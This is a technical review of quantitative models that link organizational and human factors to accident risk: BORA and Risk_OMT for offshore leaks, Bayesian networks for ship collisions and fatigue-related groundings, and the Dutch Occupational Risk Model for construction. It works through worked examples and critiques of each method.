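The Norwegian project BORA (Barrier and Operational Risk Analysis) extended the multiplication. *Operational risk analysis* (Haugen, Seljelid and colleagues, 2007) classified 94 leaks on the Norwegian continental shelf, most of them from 2002 to 2005. Latent errors during maintenance and other work on the equipment caused 44%, and technical failures caused 31%. In a typical sequence, a mechanic fits a flange badly, the mechanic's own check and a colleague's independent check both miss the mistake, and gas escapes after the equipment restarts. BORA uses a fault tree for each check and starts with industry average probabilities.

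The analyst then adjusts each average for the platform's risk influencing factors, which are conditions such as time pressure or competence that make the event more or less likely. Experts give each factor a weight. For the event "the independent check was specified but nobody did it", one workshop gave work practice 0.45, supervision 0.27, communication 0.18 and time pressure 0.09. Each factor also gets a grade from A, the best standard in the industry, through C, the average, to F, the worst practice. The adjusted probability is

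P = P(average) × (w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + w₃Q₃ + …)

where w is a factor's weight and Q is the multiplier for its grade. To set the multipliers, experts judge the lowest and highest probabilities that the event could have on any platform. If these are a tenth of the average and ten times the average, A has a multiplier of 0.1, C has 1 and F has 10, and straight lines between these points give 4 for D. A platform with a D for work practice and a C for everything else then has 0.45 × 4 + 0.55 × 1 = 2.4 times the average probability of a skipped check.

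In BORA's second case study, the team gave D a multiplier of 2.5 and kept the same values for A, C and F, so the same platform would have 1.7 times the average probability. The meaning of the letters varied too. In the general method, F meant the worst practice in the industry, but in the case study's expert meetings it meant a condition below minimum regulatory requirements. These definitions differ because the worst practice in a well-run industry could still meet those requirements.

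The case study also compared four sources of grades for one platform: a workforce survey, a technical audit, expert judgment and accident investigations. The survey produced only small adjustments, either because the platform was ordinary or because the questions could not pick up the differences that matter. Two or three operations staff took part in the expert meetings. They agreed easily and gave no grade below a D, and every combined multiplier was 1 or less. Yet the platform had more leaks than average. Haugen and colleagues suspected optimism but could not rule out that conditions were good. A single platform's leak count depends partly on luck, so it cannot show whether the grades were accurate. But agreement among people who work together is only weak evidence that they were.

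### A grade as evidence of a hidden condition

BORA treats a grade as the true condition, whereas its successor, Risk_OMT, treats it as an imperfect observation of a hidden true condition. In the mathematics given in *Risk_OMT* (Vatn, 2011), each factor has a true value between 0 (best) and 1 (worst). The six grades divide this range into equal intervals, and each grade represents the midpoint of its interval, so A is 1/12, C is 5/12, D is 7/12 and F is 11/12.

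Vatn describes the uncertainty about the true value with a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and it becomes narrower as the two numbers grow. They behave like counts in an experiment with two outcomes. A proportion s estimated from n trials has a variance of s(1 − s)/n, so a score s with variance V carries as much information as n = s(1 − s)/V trials. The update adds these imaginary trials to the starting values α₀ and β₀:

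α = α₀ + s²(1 − s)/V

β = β₀ + s(1 − s)²/V

Suppose an audit gives time pressure a D, and the score has a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1). The grade is equivalent to about 24.3 trials, of which 14.2 count toward "bad" and 10.1 toward "good". The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when little is known beforehand, sets α₀ and β₀ to 0.5. This gives α = 14.7, β = 10.6 and a mean of 0.58, almost exactly the score for a D.

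The grade's reliability mainly affects the width of the curve. With a variance of 0.01, there is about a 5% chance that time pressure is actually average or better. With a variance of 0.04, that chance rises to about 20%, while the mean barely changes, to 0.57.

### How the worst case sets the answer

The next step turns the 0.58 into an event probability. Vatn fixes three points: the lowest probability at 0, the industry average at 5/12 and the highest probability at 1. Between them the analyst can draw straight lines or use geometric interpolation, in which equal steps in the condition multiply the probability by equal amounts. Vatn recommends the geometric version when the extremes are far apart. If M is the highest probability divided by the average, then for any condition r worse than average

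probability = average × M^((r − 5/12) / (7/12))

At 0.58, the exponent is 0.28. If M is 10, the event is 10^0.28 = 1.9 times as likely as the industry average. The table repeats the calculation for other values of M. Its last column covers a minimal cut set of two events that both depend on time pressure, such as a bad repair and a missed check.

| Worst-case multiplier M | Geometric interpolation | Straight-line interpolation | Two events, geometric |
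|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 2.6 | 9.1 | 6.7 |

The grade is the same in every row. With M at 10, switching from the geometric curve to a straight line has a larger effect than tripling M and keeping the geometric curve. Experts or analysts choose both the curve and M. In BORA, experts judge the upper limit for each event, and in Risk_OMT, the analyst specifies it. The limit is hard to judge from experience because it describes a platform where every relevant factor has an F, and Vatn does not expect to see an F in practice.

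Strictly, Risk_OMT averages the event probability over the whole beta curve instead of calculating it at the mean. With M at 10, this raises the answer from 1.9 to about 2.0. Because the geometric curve bends upward, values above the mean raise the average more than values below it lower it. The scale is also slightly inconsistent. Vatn defines the highest probability as the one that applies when every factor has an F, but an F is 11/12 and the curve reaches its maximum only at 1, so a platform with all Fs would get 7.2 times the average instead of 10 times.

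### Local conditions and the managers behind them

Risk_OMT has two levels of risk influencing factors. Local factors, such as time pressure or technical documentation, directly affect the events in the fault tree. Management factors, such as the management of tasks or of information, affect them only through the local factors. Each local factor depends on exactly one management factor. Before seeing the local grade, the analyst expects the local condition to match the management condition. Another variance represents how firmly the analyst expects this. It is 0.04 for a weak link between the two levels, 0.01 for a medium one and 0.0025 for a strong one.

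This variance can matter more than the grade. Suppose the analyst is sure that task management deserves a B, but time pressure gets the same D as before. M is 10, and the best case is a tenth of the average.

| Link between management and local condition | Mean estimate of time pressure | Event probability relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.54 | 1.6 |
| Medium | 0.44 | 1.1 |
| Strong | 0.33 | 0.6 |

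With a strong link, the good management grade outweighs the direct evidence, and the platform is rated safer than average despite its D for time pressure. Scores from many platforms could show how much local grades typically differ from management grades, but they would give only the sum of two variances, one for errors in the scores and one for real differences between the levels. Vatn therefore needs expert judgment to divide the total and suggests, if nothing better is available, assuming that the score variance is a quarter of the variance between levels. With a score variance of 0.01, this rule gives the weak link.

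When several local factors affect an event, the analyst takes a weighted average of their values and applies the curve to the result. The effects of bad factors therefore multiply. If two factors have equal weight and M is 10, an E for one and a C for the other make the event 1.9 times as likely as average. Two Es make it 3.7 times as likely, which is 1.9 squared, allowing for rounding.

Vatn also allows bad factors to reinforce each other beyond this, as when tired staff face a confusing procedure. The extra effect applies only if every factor in a chosen set of two or three is worse than average, and it grows linearly from zero at C to its full size at F. With an interaction weight of 0.2, the two Es make the event 5.5 times as likely instead of 3.7. Two Fs make it about 15 times as likely, which exceeds the supposed maximum of 10. Vatn accepts this as cautious, because if the ordinary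 weights were reduced to prevent it, a platform with all Cs would no longer have the average probability. Risk_OMT has no corresponding extra reduction in probability for combinations of good factors.

### Joining a Bayesian network to a fault tree

Risk_OMT has two versions. In the full version, one Bayesian network contains everything from the management factors to the leak. The hybrid version uses a network only for the risk influencing factors. It calculates one probability for each basic event and passes these to an ordinary fault tree or event tree, so a company can keep the trees it already has.

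The hybrid loses part of the common-cause effect of a shared factor such as time pressure, because the fault tree uses only separate averages for the repair and the check. In the worked example with M at 10, multiplying the two averages gives a joint probability about 15% lower than in the full version. The gap would grow with a larger M or a less reliable grade.

Vatn adds a common-cause term for cases where one person's mistake makes another's more likely. The term starts at 0.05 for most kinds of failure, and the analyst multiplies or divides it according to how close together the tasks are in time, whether the same crew does both, how stressed the crew is and how complex the work is. Suppose a repair goes wrong with probability 0.01, the check misses a mistake with probability 0.1, and stress and complexity are moderate. If the two errors were independent, the probability of both would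 be 0.001. The term raises this to 0.00175 if the same crew checks its own work, but only to 0.00108 if a different crew does. Vatn deliberately assumed less dependence than the literature on human reliability, which mostly concerns crews responding to an emergency.

Researchers at Delft chose a single network for the oil and gas industry. *Modelling human and organizational behaviour in a high-risk operation*, by Sillem, Lin and colleagues, describes how the network combines a company's existing accident diagrams with I-Risk's management model and a model of incentives, including bonuses, promotion and pressure from colleagues. This would let an analyst ask, for example, how a production bonus affects the chance of a leak. The published diagram, however, uses illustrative numbers rather than observed data.

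### What the Norwegian evaluations show

*Risk modelling of maintenance work on major process equipment* (Vinnem, Bye and colleagues, 2012) presented Risk_OMT, a model for offshore maintenance. *Evaluation of the Risk OMT model for maintenance work* (Gran, Bye and colleagues, 2012) concluded that the model gives a good basis for ranking measures to reduce risk. To rank them, an analyst shifts one factor's expected value slightly and calculates how much the leak frequency changes. For a management factor, the analyst also shifts the grades of all the local factors that depend on it, because the old local grades would otherwise hide most of the improvement.

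A ranking of the factors is less sensitive to M than the leak frequency is. If M is the same for every event, raising it makes all the factors look more important and may leave their order unchanged. The order is less reliable if the experts chose a high M for maintenance errors and a low one for inspection errors.

Dahl, Kilskar and colleagues (2017), in *Measures against hydrocarbon leaks*, reviewed BORA and Risk_OMT for the oil company Statoil, which wanted to know what measures prevent leaks. They considered Risk_OMT reasonable for the purpose but very demanding because of the data and expert judgments it needs. They stressed that its outputs are predictions, not observed effects. They found no method that measured the effect of a change by counting leaks before and after it, and thought leaks were too rare for that. Gran and colleagues' evaluation therefore supports using the model to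 compare options consistently, but does not show that a platform with worse grades leaks more.

### Learning the network from accident reports

Yang, Demichela and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven Bayesian network of management and organizational factors*, avoided most of the expert weights. They took 893 process industry accidents between 1980 and 2022 from eMARS, the European Commission's database of major accidents. For each accident, they recorded whether the database listed each of 23 technical, human and organizational factors as a cause.

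An algorithm first tested which factors remained associated after allowing for the others, then searched for the arrangement of arrows between them that best fitted the data. The researchers ran it on 2,500 random resamples of the accidents and kept the arrows that appeared in at least 85% of the results. They also relied on judgment, deciding that procedures influence training rather than the reverse because procedures come first.

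Five organizational factors survived: design, process analysis, procedures, training and supervision. Arrows run directly from procedures and training to operator error, and from supervision to willful disobedience. Design had no effect on human error in the sensitivity analysis, so the final network leaves it out. The learned probabilities for operator error are:

| Training listed as a cause | Procedures listed as a cause | Probability that operator error is also listed |
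|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.11 |
| No | Yes | 0.36 |
| Yes | No | 0.44 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.60 |

These figures do not fit Risk_OMT's assumption that bad factors multiply or reinforce each other. Compared with the first row, poor procedures alone raise the odds of operator error about 4.6 times and poor training alone about 6.6 times. If the effects multiplied, the two together would raise the odds about 30 times, but in the table they raise them only about 12 times. One reason may be that either weakness is enough to explain an error, so the second adds less. Another may be that investigators who have found one explanation look less hard for another.

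The second possibility points to the main weakness of the data. "No" in the table means only that the database did not list training as a cause, so the training may still have been poor. An investigator who blames an operator may also be more likely to ask about the operator's training, so the network partly describes how people explain accidents.

An accident database also contains no plants that ran safely. It can still give the right odds ratio between poor training and operator error, but only if poor training leads to accidents solely through operator error. If poor training also causes accidents through bad maintenance, for example, the database will include many cases with poor training and no operator error, and the link between poor training and operator error will look weaker than it is.

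Accident reports cannot give an error rate for normal work either. In the raw network, the probability of human error is 0.19, because every case was an accident. Yang and colleagues tried to correct this with the SPAR-H error rate of 0.001 for an action. In the adjusted network, the error probability is 0.013 when procedures are adequate and 0.078 when they are not. The overall rate must lie between the two, so it is more than ten times the SPAR-H figure. They say the relative strength of the factors matters more to them than the absolute rate. By their estimates, inadequate training makes errors 7.5 times as likely, inadequate procedures 6 times, inadequate supervision 2.6 times and inadequate process analysis 1.9 times.

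On data held back from the learning, the network was wrong about operator error in 17.4% of cases. Operator error occurred in roughly 19% of accidents or slightly fewer, so always guessing "no operator error" would have been about as accurate. The ranking of training and procedures above the other factors is plausible, but it rests on associations in the reports and not on an ability to predict which accidents will involve an error.

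### Counting the jobs that went right

Leak records are useful for modeling the average platform. Fossan and Sæbø describe a leak model, PLOFAM, whose current version reproduces the number of leaks above 0.1 kilograms per second on the Norwegian shelf from 2006 to 2017. BORA's 94 leaks also show which kinds of work go wrong most often. But they do not show how many similar jobs went well under the same conditions, so they cannot supply the weights or the worst-case multiplier. The data also quickly become sparse when subdivided. Errors in recertifying pressure safety valves cause about one leak a year across all Norwegian installations, so ten years of records give about ten leaks to divide among all the combinations of grades.

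Errors caught before they cause a leak are more numerous than leaks. Vatn points out that every maintenance job is a trial that succeeds or fails, and shows how to estimate the weights and both extremes from such trials if the company also knows the platform's grades at the time of each job. This would still take a large effort. If mistakes occur in 1% of jobs at a platform with a C and in 1.9% at one with a D, a company would need records of about 2,800 jobs at each grade, with every mistake honestly reported, to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards.

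The simpler of Vatn's two estimation procedures would also understate the effect of the grades. It combines each platform's record with the pooled record of all platforms, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero when a platform has had no failures. With ten platforms of equal size, one that makes twice as many mistakes as average would appear to make only 9% more than average, so the estimated worst-case multiplier would be too low. Vatn's alternative, a maximum likelihood calculation, avoids the problem by using the failure counts directly.

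## Crew competence, fatigue and regulation in shipping models

The oil and gas models describe one company's management, but a ship's safety also depends on the yard that built it, the ports it uses and its regulators. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has a procedure called Formal Safety Assessment for weighing the risk that a proposed rule would remove against the rule's cost. The procedure's general model puts the ship's equipment at the center, surrounded by the people on board, then the company's management, and finally everyone else with an interest in shipping.

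In February 2006, Japan suggested using Bayesian networks in these assessments because fault trees and event trees alone could not represent such a complex system. *A Bayesian Belief Network modelling of organisational factors in risk analysis* (Trucco, Cagno and colleagues, 2008) reports this proposal and presents such a network, linked to a fault tree for collisions.

### The 80% assumption

A simpler approach is to assign people a fixed share of the risk. The Prince William Sound study estimated how much oil ships might spill in the Alaskan waters where the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989. It relied on the 80–20 rule for human error and technical failure.

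The National Academies give weather as one reason why the true share of risk due to human error varies. Severe storms may cause much of the risk on some routes without any human error. In calm waters, more of the risk may come from crews who fail to avoid obstacles. Suppose better training would halve human error. With a fixed share of 80%, the estimated risk would fall by 40% on every route. If the true shares are 50% on a stormy route and 90% on a sheltered one, the risk would fall by 25% on the first and 45% on the second. That difference would matter to a company with money to train only some of its crews.

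The share of accidents attributed to human error also depends on how reliable the equipment is. *Common patterns in aggregated accident analysis charts from human fatigue-related groundings* (Akhtar and Utne, 2014) cites an estimate that human actions were involved in about 30% of accidents in 1960–1980 and 70–80% in the 1990s, as equipment became more reliable. If 100 accidents include 30 human errors and 70 technical failures, and better engineering prevents 60 of the technical failures, the human share rises from 30% to 75% even though crews make as many errors as before. A model meant to guide decisions about crews therefore has to estimate how particular conditions affect particular errors.

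### From shipyards and regulators to basic events

As part of a European project to design safer high-speed craft, Trucco and colleagues interviewed ship operators, shipyards and classification societies, the private bodies that certify ships. They described what each party does when everyone follows the rules, then turned this description into a network with five groups of variables: operator, shipyard, port, regulator and environment. The operator's variables include training, manning and maintenance. The shipyard's include its resources and the ship's control equipment, and the port's include traffic management. The regulator's variables are rules and standards, and the environment's include traffic density and visibility.

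The network's probabilities are the judgments of a panel of six experts, who filled in the conditional probability tables. For each influence involving two or more variables, they gave a lowest and a highest value, then revised their answers over several rounds and in further interviews, which brought their estimates closer together.

The fault tree's top event is a collision in open sea. Trucco and colleagues linked 64 of its basic events to the network, 38 of them human errors and 26 technical failures. Each link is an "organizational configuration variable", which lists every combination of the conditions that matter for one basic event. For an error by the helmsman, the conditions are the crew's knowledge, whether the ship's position is correct and whether the GPS works. Each condition has two states, so there are eight combinations. When more than three conditions matter, the researchers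 suggest keeping only the most influential.

### The helmsman's error

The experts did not estimate how often a helmsman makes an error in each combination of conditions. They started from the fact of an error and judged how likely it was that each combination had been present. Trucco and colleagues then apply Bayes' theorem:

P(error | conditions) = P(error) × P(conditions | error) / P(conditions)

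The average error probability comes from accident statistics or another model. The experts' answer goes in the numerator of the fraction, and the network supplies the frequency of the conditions for the denominator. Trucco and colleagues argue that experts find it easier to judge how conditions change a known average than to estimate an error probability from scratch.

In the table below, the experts' answers are real. The frequencies of the conditions and the average error probability of 0.001 are illustrative.

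| Crew knowledge | Position | GPS | Share of errors (experts) | Share of time (illustrative) | Multiplier | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Correct | Working | 5% | 60% | 0.08 | 0.00008 |
| High | Correct | Out of order | 5% | 4% | 1.25 | 0.00125 |
| High | Incorrect | Working | 10% | 8% | 1.25 | 0.00125 |
| High | Incorrect | Out of order | 10% | 2% | 5.0 | 0.005 |
| Low | Correct | Working | 15% | 18% | 0.83 | 0.0008 |
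| Low | Correct | Out of order | 15% | 2% | 7.5 | 0.0075 |
| Low | Incorrect | Working | 15% | 4% | 3.75 | 0.00375 |
| Low | Incorrect | Out of order | 25% | 2% | 12.5 | 0.0125 |

An error is 150 times as likely in the last row as in the first. The experts' answers account for a factor of 5 and the frequencies for a factor of 30. If all eight combinations were equally common, an error would be only five times as likely in the worst combination as in the best. If the worst combination occurred in one hour out of 10,000, the formula would give an error probability of 2.5, which is impossible. This can happen because the method doesn't require the experts' answers to be consistent with the frequencies.

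The answers about the GPS suggest that the experts misunderstood the question. In three of the four pairs of rows, they gave the same share of errors whether the GPS was working or not, apparently judging that it makes no difference to the helmsman. If the GPS works most of the time, however, equal shares imply in the formula that a broken GPS is much more dangerous than a working one, 15 times as dangerous in the first pair. The experts may have rated how bad each combination is, which is a natural reading of the question, and the formula then divided their ratings by frequencies that they had not considered.

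### Crew characteristics and compliance

The researchers kept the minimal cut sets that account for at least 80% of the collision probability. The crew's performance influences all 25 critical basic events in these sets, and crew training influences 9. Cut sets that include confusion about the other ship's movements account for 62% of the probability. Those that include a failure of communication on board account for 51%, and those that include failure to use the radar account for 0.15%.

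Trucco and colleagues then compared two improvements: a better crew, and better rules combined with better compliance with IMO rules. They tested both in conditions like those of the Mediterranean (dense traffic, good weather) and the North Sea (less traffic, bad weather). A better crew reduced the probability of a collision by about an order of magnitude more than the regulatory improvements did. The difference was larger in the North Sea, and compliance added less when the crew was already good.

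Some of this result follows from the structure of the network. Crew performance directly affects every critical event, while regulation affects many of them indirectly. Suppose a competent crew makes an error with probability 0.001 and an incompetent one with probability 0.004, and compliance raises the chance of a competent crew from 0.6 to 0.8. Replacing an incompetent crew with a competent one prevents 0.003 errors per attempt, but compliance prevents only 0.0006, because it raises the chance of a competent crew by only 0.2. Causes further from the accident tend to look weaker for this reason, even if they are the only ones a government can change.

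The division between crew and rules is also somewhat artificial. An international convention, STCW, sets standards for seafarers' training, so a successful rule may appear in the model as a better crew. Some rules also move risk elsewhere. In *Risk Modeling in Distributed, Large-Scale Systems* (2000), Grabowski, Merrick and colleagues, who assessed the Washington State Ferries in 1998 and 1999, give the example of a ban on sailing in fog, which can crowd the terminals with waiting vessels. A network that connects compliance to collisions in fog, but not to traffic, would overestimate how much the ban reduces risk.

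### Counting the same improvement twice

To study such an improvement, Trucco and colleagues add it to the formula as evidence, e:

P(error | conditions, e) = P(error) × P(conditions | error) / P(conditions) × P(e | error) / P(e)

This is valid if the evidence and the conditions are independent, both in general and among the cases where an error happens. But the evidence is meant to change the conditions. Better recruitment, for example, affects the helmsman's error by making high crew knowledge more common.

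Suppose a company trains every crew until its knowledge is high. In the table, knowledge is high 74% of the time and 30% of the errors happen then, so the last fraction in the formula is 0.30 / 0.74 = 0.41. The average error probability should fall from 0.001 to 0.00041. The error probability in the first row should stay at 0.00008, since that row already describes a crew with high knowledge, but the formula multiplies it by 0.41 again and gives 0.00003. If the analyst also updates how common each row is, the average falls to 0.00016, and training appears to prevent 84% of the errors instead of 59%. The independence assumption also assigns a 19% probability (0.26 × 0.74) to a crew having both low and high knowledge.

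The correct method uses the evidence to change how common each row is and leaves the rows' error probabilities alone. Trucco and colleagues describe their case study in roughly these terms, so the mistake may not have affected its results. If it did, it would have exaggerated the benefit of both the better crew and the regulatory improvements.

They also say that their method needs no separate calculation for common causes, because the network already includes the dependence between basic events. This is true only if the analyst multiplies the error probabilities before averaging them, as for the pumps with shared maintenance. If a second error depended on the conditions in the table in the same way as the helmsman's, the probability of both errors occurring together would be 5.6 times the product of their average probabilities.

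### Fatigue on the bridge

Akhtar and Utne (2014), in *Human fatigue's effect on the risk of maritime groundings*, built a Bayesian network around one crew characteristic, fatigue in the team that navigates the ship. They used 93 official reports on groundings, which Akhtar describes more fully in *Fatigue at Sea* (2014), published under the misspelled name Akhatar. British investigators wrote 31 of the reports, Australians 30 and Canadians 26, with three each from Norway and Sweden. The accidents happened between 1997 and 2012, on ships with at least seven crew members and voyages of more than a day. The researchers excluded groundings with a major technical failure and reports that did not discuss the organization. They marked each of 63 factors as present or absent and used an existing classification of human error to arrange the factors in the network.

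Fatigue was present in 41% of the reports. Inadequate manning was its strongest cause, raising the probability of fatigue by over 30%. Crews have shrunk as ships have become more automated. According to Akhtar and Utne's study of accident patterns, a very large oil tanker may now sail with 22 people, compared with 40 to 50 on a similar ship 25 years earlier. At least half of seafarers work more than 80 hours a week. In one survey, 70% reported poor sleep at sea, where noise, motion and the expectation of being woken disturb their rest.

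The network's results on watch patterns are less clear. In a 6–6 pattern, an officer works six hours and rests six, twice a day. In 8–4–4–8, the officer also works 12 hours a day but gets one rest period of eight hours and one of four. Akhtar and Utne found the least fatigue with 8–4–4–8, but the 6–6 and 12–12 patterns did better once they allowed for each pattern's effect on manning. Experiments mostly compare 6–6 with a pattern of four hours on and eight off, which has a shorter working day. A Swedish study of 30 people found signs of more fatigue with 6–6, but the difference was not statistically significant. A simulator study of 90 people found more sleepiness with 6–6.

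These schedules show that compliance with rest rules may be a poor indicator of fatigue. *Accident data-driven human fatigue analysis in maritime transport using machine learning* (Fan and Yang, 2024) summarizes the IMO's rules as requiring at least 10 hours of rest in 24 hours and 77 hours in a week, which leaves up to 91 hours a week for work. An officer on a 6–6 schedule has 84 hours of rest a week, seven more than the minimum, but never more than six hours at a time.

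### How much does fatigue matter?

Akhtar and Utne report that a fatigued operator raises the probability that a large ship on a long voyage will run aground by 23%. Akhtar (2015), *The Effects of Human Fatigue on Risk at Sea*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same network, gives the increase as 16%, and 23% as the chance that a randomly chosen ship has a fatigued bridge team. One of the two accounts is presumably wrong, and later papers repeat the 23% increase. According to the thesis, the network gives no "true numbers" and is useful for showing relative changes. Either increase is far below the fivefold increase in error probability that SPAR-H assigns to a single action by a tired operator, though a crew can make many errors without running the ship aground.

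Fatigue also mattered less than the safeguards against its effects in *Modelling the Impact of Human Fatigue on the Risk of Shipping Accidents* (Akhtar and Utne, 2014). The model builds on BORA, the Norwegian method that adjusts average probabilities according to graded conditions. In the model, making lookouts, watch alarms and radio calls from traffic controllers more reliable reduced groundings more than reducing fatigue and alcohol misuse did. Bad scores for fatigue, safety climate and manning also raised the risk more than good scores lowered it. BORA's usual multipliers would produce that result whatever the data, because the worst grade can add nine times the average probability, while the best can remove only nine-tenths of it.

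Akhatar tries to separate the causes of fatigue with logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome. Inadequate manning multiplies the odds of fatigue by 7.1 when the model includes only manning and safety climate, and by 109 when it includes about 20 factors. Only about 38 of the 93 reports involve fatigue, too few to separate so many overlapping causes, so the jump more likely reflects an unstable estimate than an enormous effect. Akhatar also misreads these figures as multiplied probabilities. Multiplying the odds by 7.1 would raise a 20% chance of fatigue to 64%, about three times as high.

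### The voyages without a report

Like the process industry database, the 93 reports cover only accidents, so they do not show how often bridge teams are fatigued on ordinary voyages. The next table keeps the 41% fixed and varies that frequency.

| Share of ordinary voyages with a fatigued bridge team | Risk of grounding with a fatigued team, relative to a rested one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 |
| 23% | 2.3 |
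| 36% | 1.2 |
| 41% | 1.0 |
| 60% | 0.5 |

If the bridge team were fatigued on 23% of ordinary voyages, which is the thesis's own figure, fatigue would more than double the risk. For fatigue to raise the risk by 16% or 23%, the team would have to be fatigued on 36% or 37% of ordinary voyages. The numbers need not match exactly, because the network does not calculate the effect this way and the 93 reports are not a random sample of groundings. But the same reports are compatible with a large effect, no effect or a protective one, depending on how often bridge teams were fatigued on ships that nobody investigated.

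The 41% is uncertain because it depends on what investigators looked for. *Seafarer fatigue*, a systematic review, mentions another study in which only 5.6% of casualty reports cited fatigue. Akhtar and Utne's accident study cites Norwegian figures from 2006, when officers falling asleep on watch contributed to at least 8 of 88 groundings. Fatigue is harder to confirm after an accident than a broken rudder, because the officer may have slept by the time investigators arrive.

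Fan and Yang used an algorithm to build a network from accident records. Of the 82,909 records they took from Canada's Transportation Safety Board, covering 1995 to March 2022, only 310 included an investigation of fatigue. After they removed duplicates and cases with no stated result, 104 remained. They then used a statistical procedure to cut 23 recorded circumstances to five: light, type of accident, type of waters, visibility and damage to the ship. The network estimates the probability that investigators judged fatigue to have contributed to an accident.

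| Circumstance | Probability that fatigue contributed |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 9% |
| Night | 39% |
| Twilight | 67% |
| Light not known | 64% |
| Grounding | 54% |
| Collision | 46% |
| Person seriously injured or killed | 6% |

The difference between day and night makes sense, since people are sleepier at night. But not all of the network's associations are causal. Missing information about light cannot cause fatigue, and neither can damage to the ship, which happens after the error. The network predicts what investigators concluded, and it has no variables for sleep, working hours or manning. Fan and Yang tested it on one later accident, in which a passenger vessel touched bottom in daylight in October 2022. It gave fatigue a probability near zero, which matched the investigators' conclusion. This was an easy test because the network already put the probability of fatigue in daylight at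 only 9%.

One suggested use of the network is to help authorities choose which accidents deserve a detailed fatigue investigation. If investigators already suspect fatigue mainly at night, this use would reinforce the habit. They would examine night-time accidents more closely, find more fatigue in them and feed those findings into the next version of the network.

Learning only from accidents can create false links between factors as well as weaken real ones. Suppose that fatigue affects 20% of voyages and poor visibility 10%, independently. The risk of grounding is 1 in 10,000 on a normal voyage. Fatigue adds 4 in 10,000 and poor visibility adds 9 in 10,000. Among the ships that run aground, the crew is fatigued in 56% of the cases with good visibility but only 26% of those with poor visibility. An algorithm trained only on the groundings would therefore link poor visibility to less fatigue.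 This false link appears because groundings in good visibility must have some other cause, and fatigue is a common one.

Other networks of this kind have the same limit. *Seafarer competency analysis* uses accident reports to relate crew skills to types of accident. It can show that a skill is missing more often in collisions than in groundings, but not how many crews lack the skill and arrive safely. *Dynamic risk modelling of maritime accidents based on HFACS-PV and Bayesian Networks* builds a network for narrow waterways from expert judgment and reports from the Dover Strait for 2004 to 2020. The experts can make up for the missing data on safe voyages only if they know what ordinary voyages are like.

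Some datasets include ships that had no incidents, so these can be compared with ships that did. *Exploring Key Factors for Long-Term Vessel Incident Risk Prediction* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses 131,652 records, each describing one vessel on one date, and 125,892 of them had no incident in the following year. The predictors include earlier incidents, faults found by port inspectors, and the track records of the operating company and the flag state (the country where the ship is registered). Before training their model, Chen and colleagues raised the share of records followed by an incident from 4% to 41%. This helps an algorithm learn from rare cases, but it makes the outputs too high to use as yearly probabilities without a correction. The records also contain no information on crew fatigue.

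### Predicting alertness from sleep and time of day

Fatigue can also be estimated without an accident. Alertness models generally combine two effects. The need for sleep builds up while a person is awake, and the body clock lowers alertness in the early morning whether or not the person has slept. A simplified version, with illustrative constants, is

alertness = 14 × e^(−0.035 × hours awake) + 2.5 × cos(2π × (hour of the day − 17) / 24)

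An officer who has been awake for ten hours scores 12.4 at 17:00. A colleague who has been awake for six hours scores only 8.8 at 05:00, because the clock term is at its highest at 17:00 and its lowest at 05:00. An officer who has been awake for 22 hours at 05:00 scores 4.0. Akhtar and Utne's network can only represent each of them as fatigued or not fatigued.

Predictions of this kind can rank watch patterns. In one set described by Fan and Yang, predicted severe sleepiness on duty was highest for officers working from midnight to noon in a two-person watch system, and lowest in a three-person system with changeovers at 02:00, 07:00, 12:00, 17:00 and 22:00. The simulator study of 90 people found that sleepiness peaked between 04:00 and 08:00, about when the body clock would produce a peak. Industry already uses simpler tools, such as the calculator in OGP/IPIECA's *Assessing risks from operator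 fatigue* (2014), guidance for oil and gas companies, which estimates a worker's likely fatigue from recent sleep.

An alertness model takes the schedule as given. It can calculate how four hours of sleep will affect an officer, but not whether the company hired too few people or pressed the captain to save time in port. A network like Akhtar and Utne's includes those causes. The simplest alertness models also omit boredom, and they overestimate how alert an officer will be after a rest period when the engine kept the officer awake. A score of 8.8 is not an error probability, so analysts must still find out how often officers with that score miss a turn and how often a lookout or an alarm catches the mistake.

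SAFTE-FAST, a commercial alertness model, needs only sleep or duty records, which exist for safe voyages too. Its makers describe using it to judge whether fatigue contributed to an incident. An analyst could apply such a model to groundings and to a random sample of uneventful voyages, using the same threshold for "fatigued". If the fatigue rate on uneventful voyages were near 36%, a sample of about 400 would be enough to estimate it to within five percentage points.

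The groundings would then be the less precise half of the comparison, because with 93 of them the 41% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Even if the background rate were known to be exactly 36%, the relative risk could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.9.

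## Safety climate and site conditions in construction models

Work accidents are far more frequent than reactor core damage or ship groundings, so analysts of construction have more data. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, reports that across all industries in the Netherlands, 230,000 workers have an accident each year and 80 to 90 die. But a construction site is harder to describe than a ship. It is temporary, its guardrails and scaffolds move as the building grows, and several layers of subcontractors may work on it, each with its own managers.

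Even a large set of accidents has the same problem as the 93 grounding reports. To find out whether a missing guardrail makes a fall more likely, analysts also need to know how often guardrails are missing when nobody falls.

### Accidents per hour of exposure

The Dutch government paid for the Occupational Risk Model, which began as a project called WORM and includes ordinary work as well as accidents. *The quantification of occupational risk* (Aneziris, de Baedts and colleagues, 2008) describes the model. Analysts coded about 9,000 serious accidents that the labor inspectorate had investigated between January 1998 and February 2004, and sorted them into 64 hazards, such as falling from a roof. In November 2006, a polling company asked 30,000 people how many hours they had been exposed to each hazard at work in the previous week. Dividing the number of accidents by the workforce's total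 hours of exposure gives a risk per hour.

| Hazard | Exposure (millions of hours) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| On foot near moving vehicles | 4,000 | 46 | 1.2 |
| Fall from a fixed scaffold | 400 | 7 | 1.8 |
| Fall from a leaning ladder | 760 | 18 | 2.4 |
| Fall from a mobile scaffold | 140 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Fall from a roof | 190 | 43 | 23 |

Vehicles and roofs killed about the same number of people, but an hour on a roof was about 20 times as dangerous as an hour near vehicles. The figures also cast doubt on a Dutch policy of discouraging ladders in favor of scaffolds. By this estimate, a mobile scaffold is safer than a ladder only if it cuts the time for the job by more than half.

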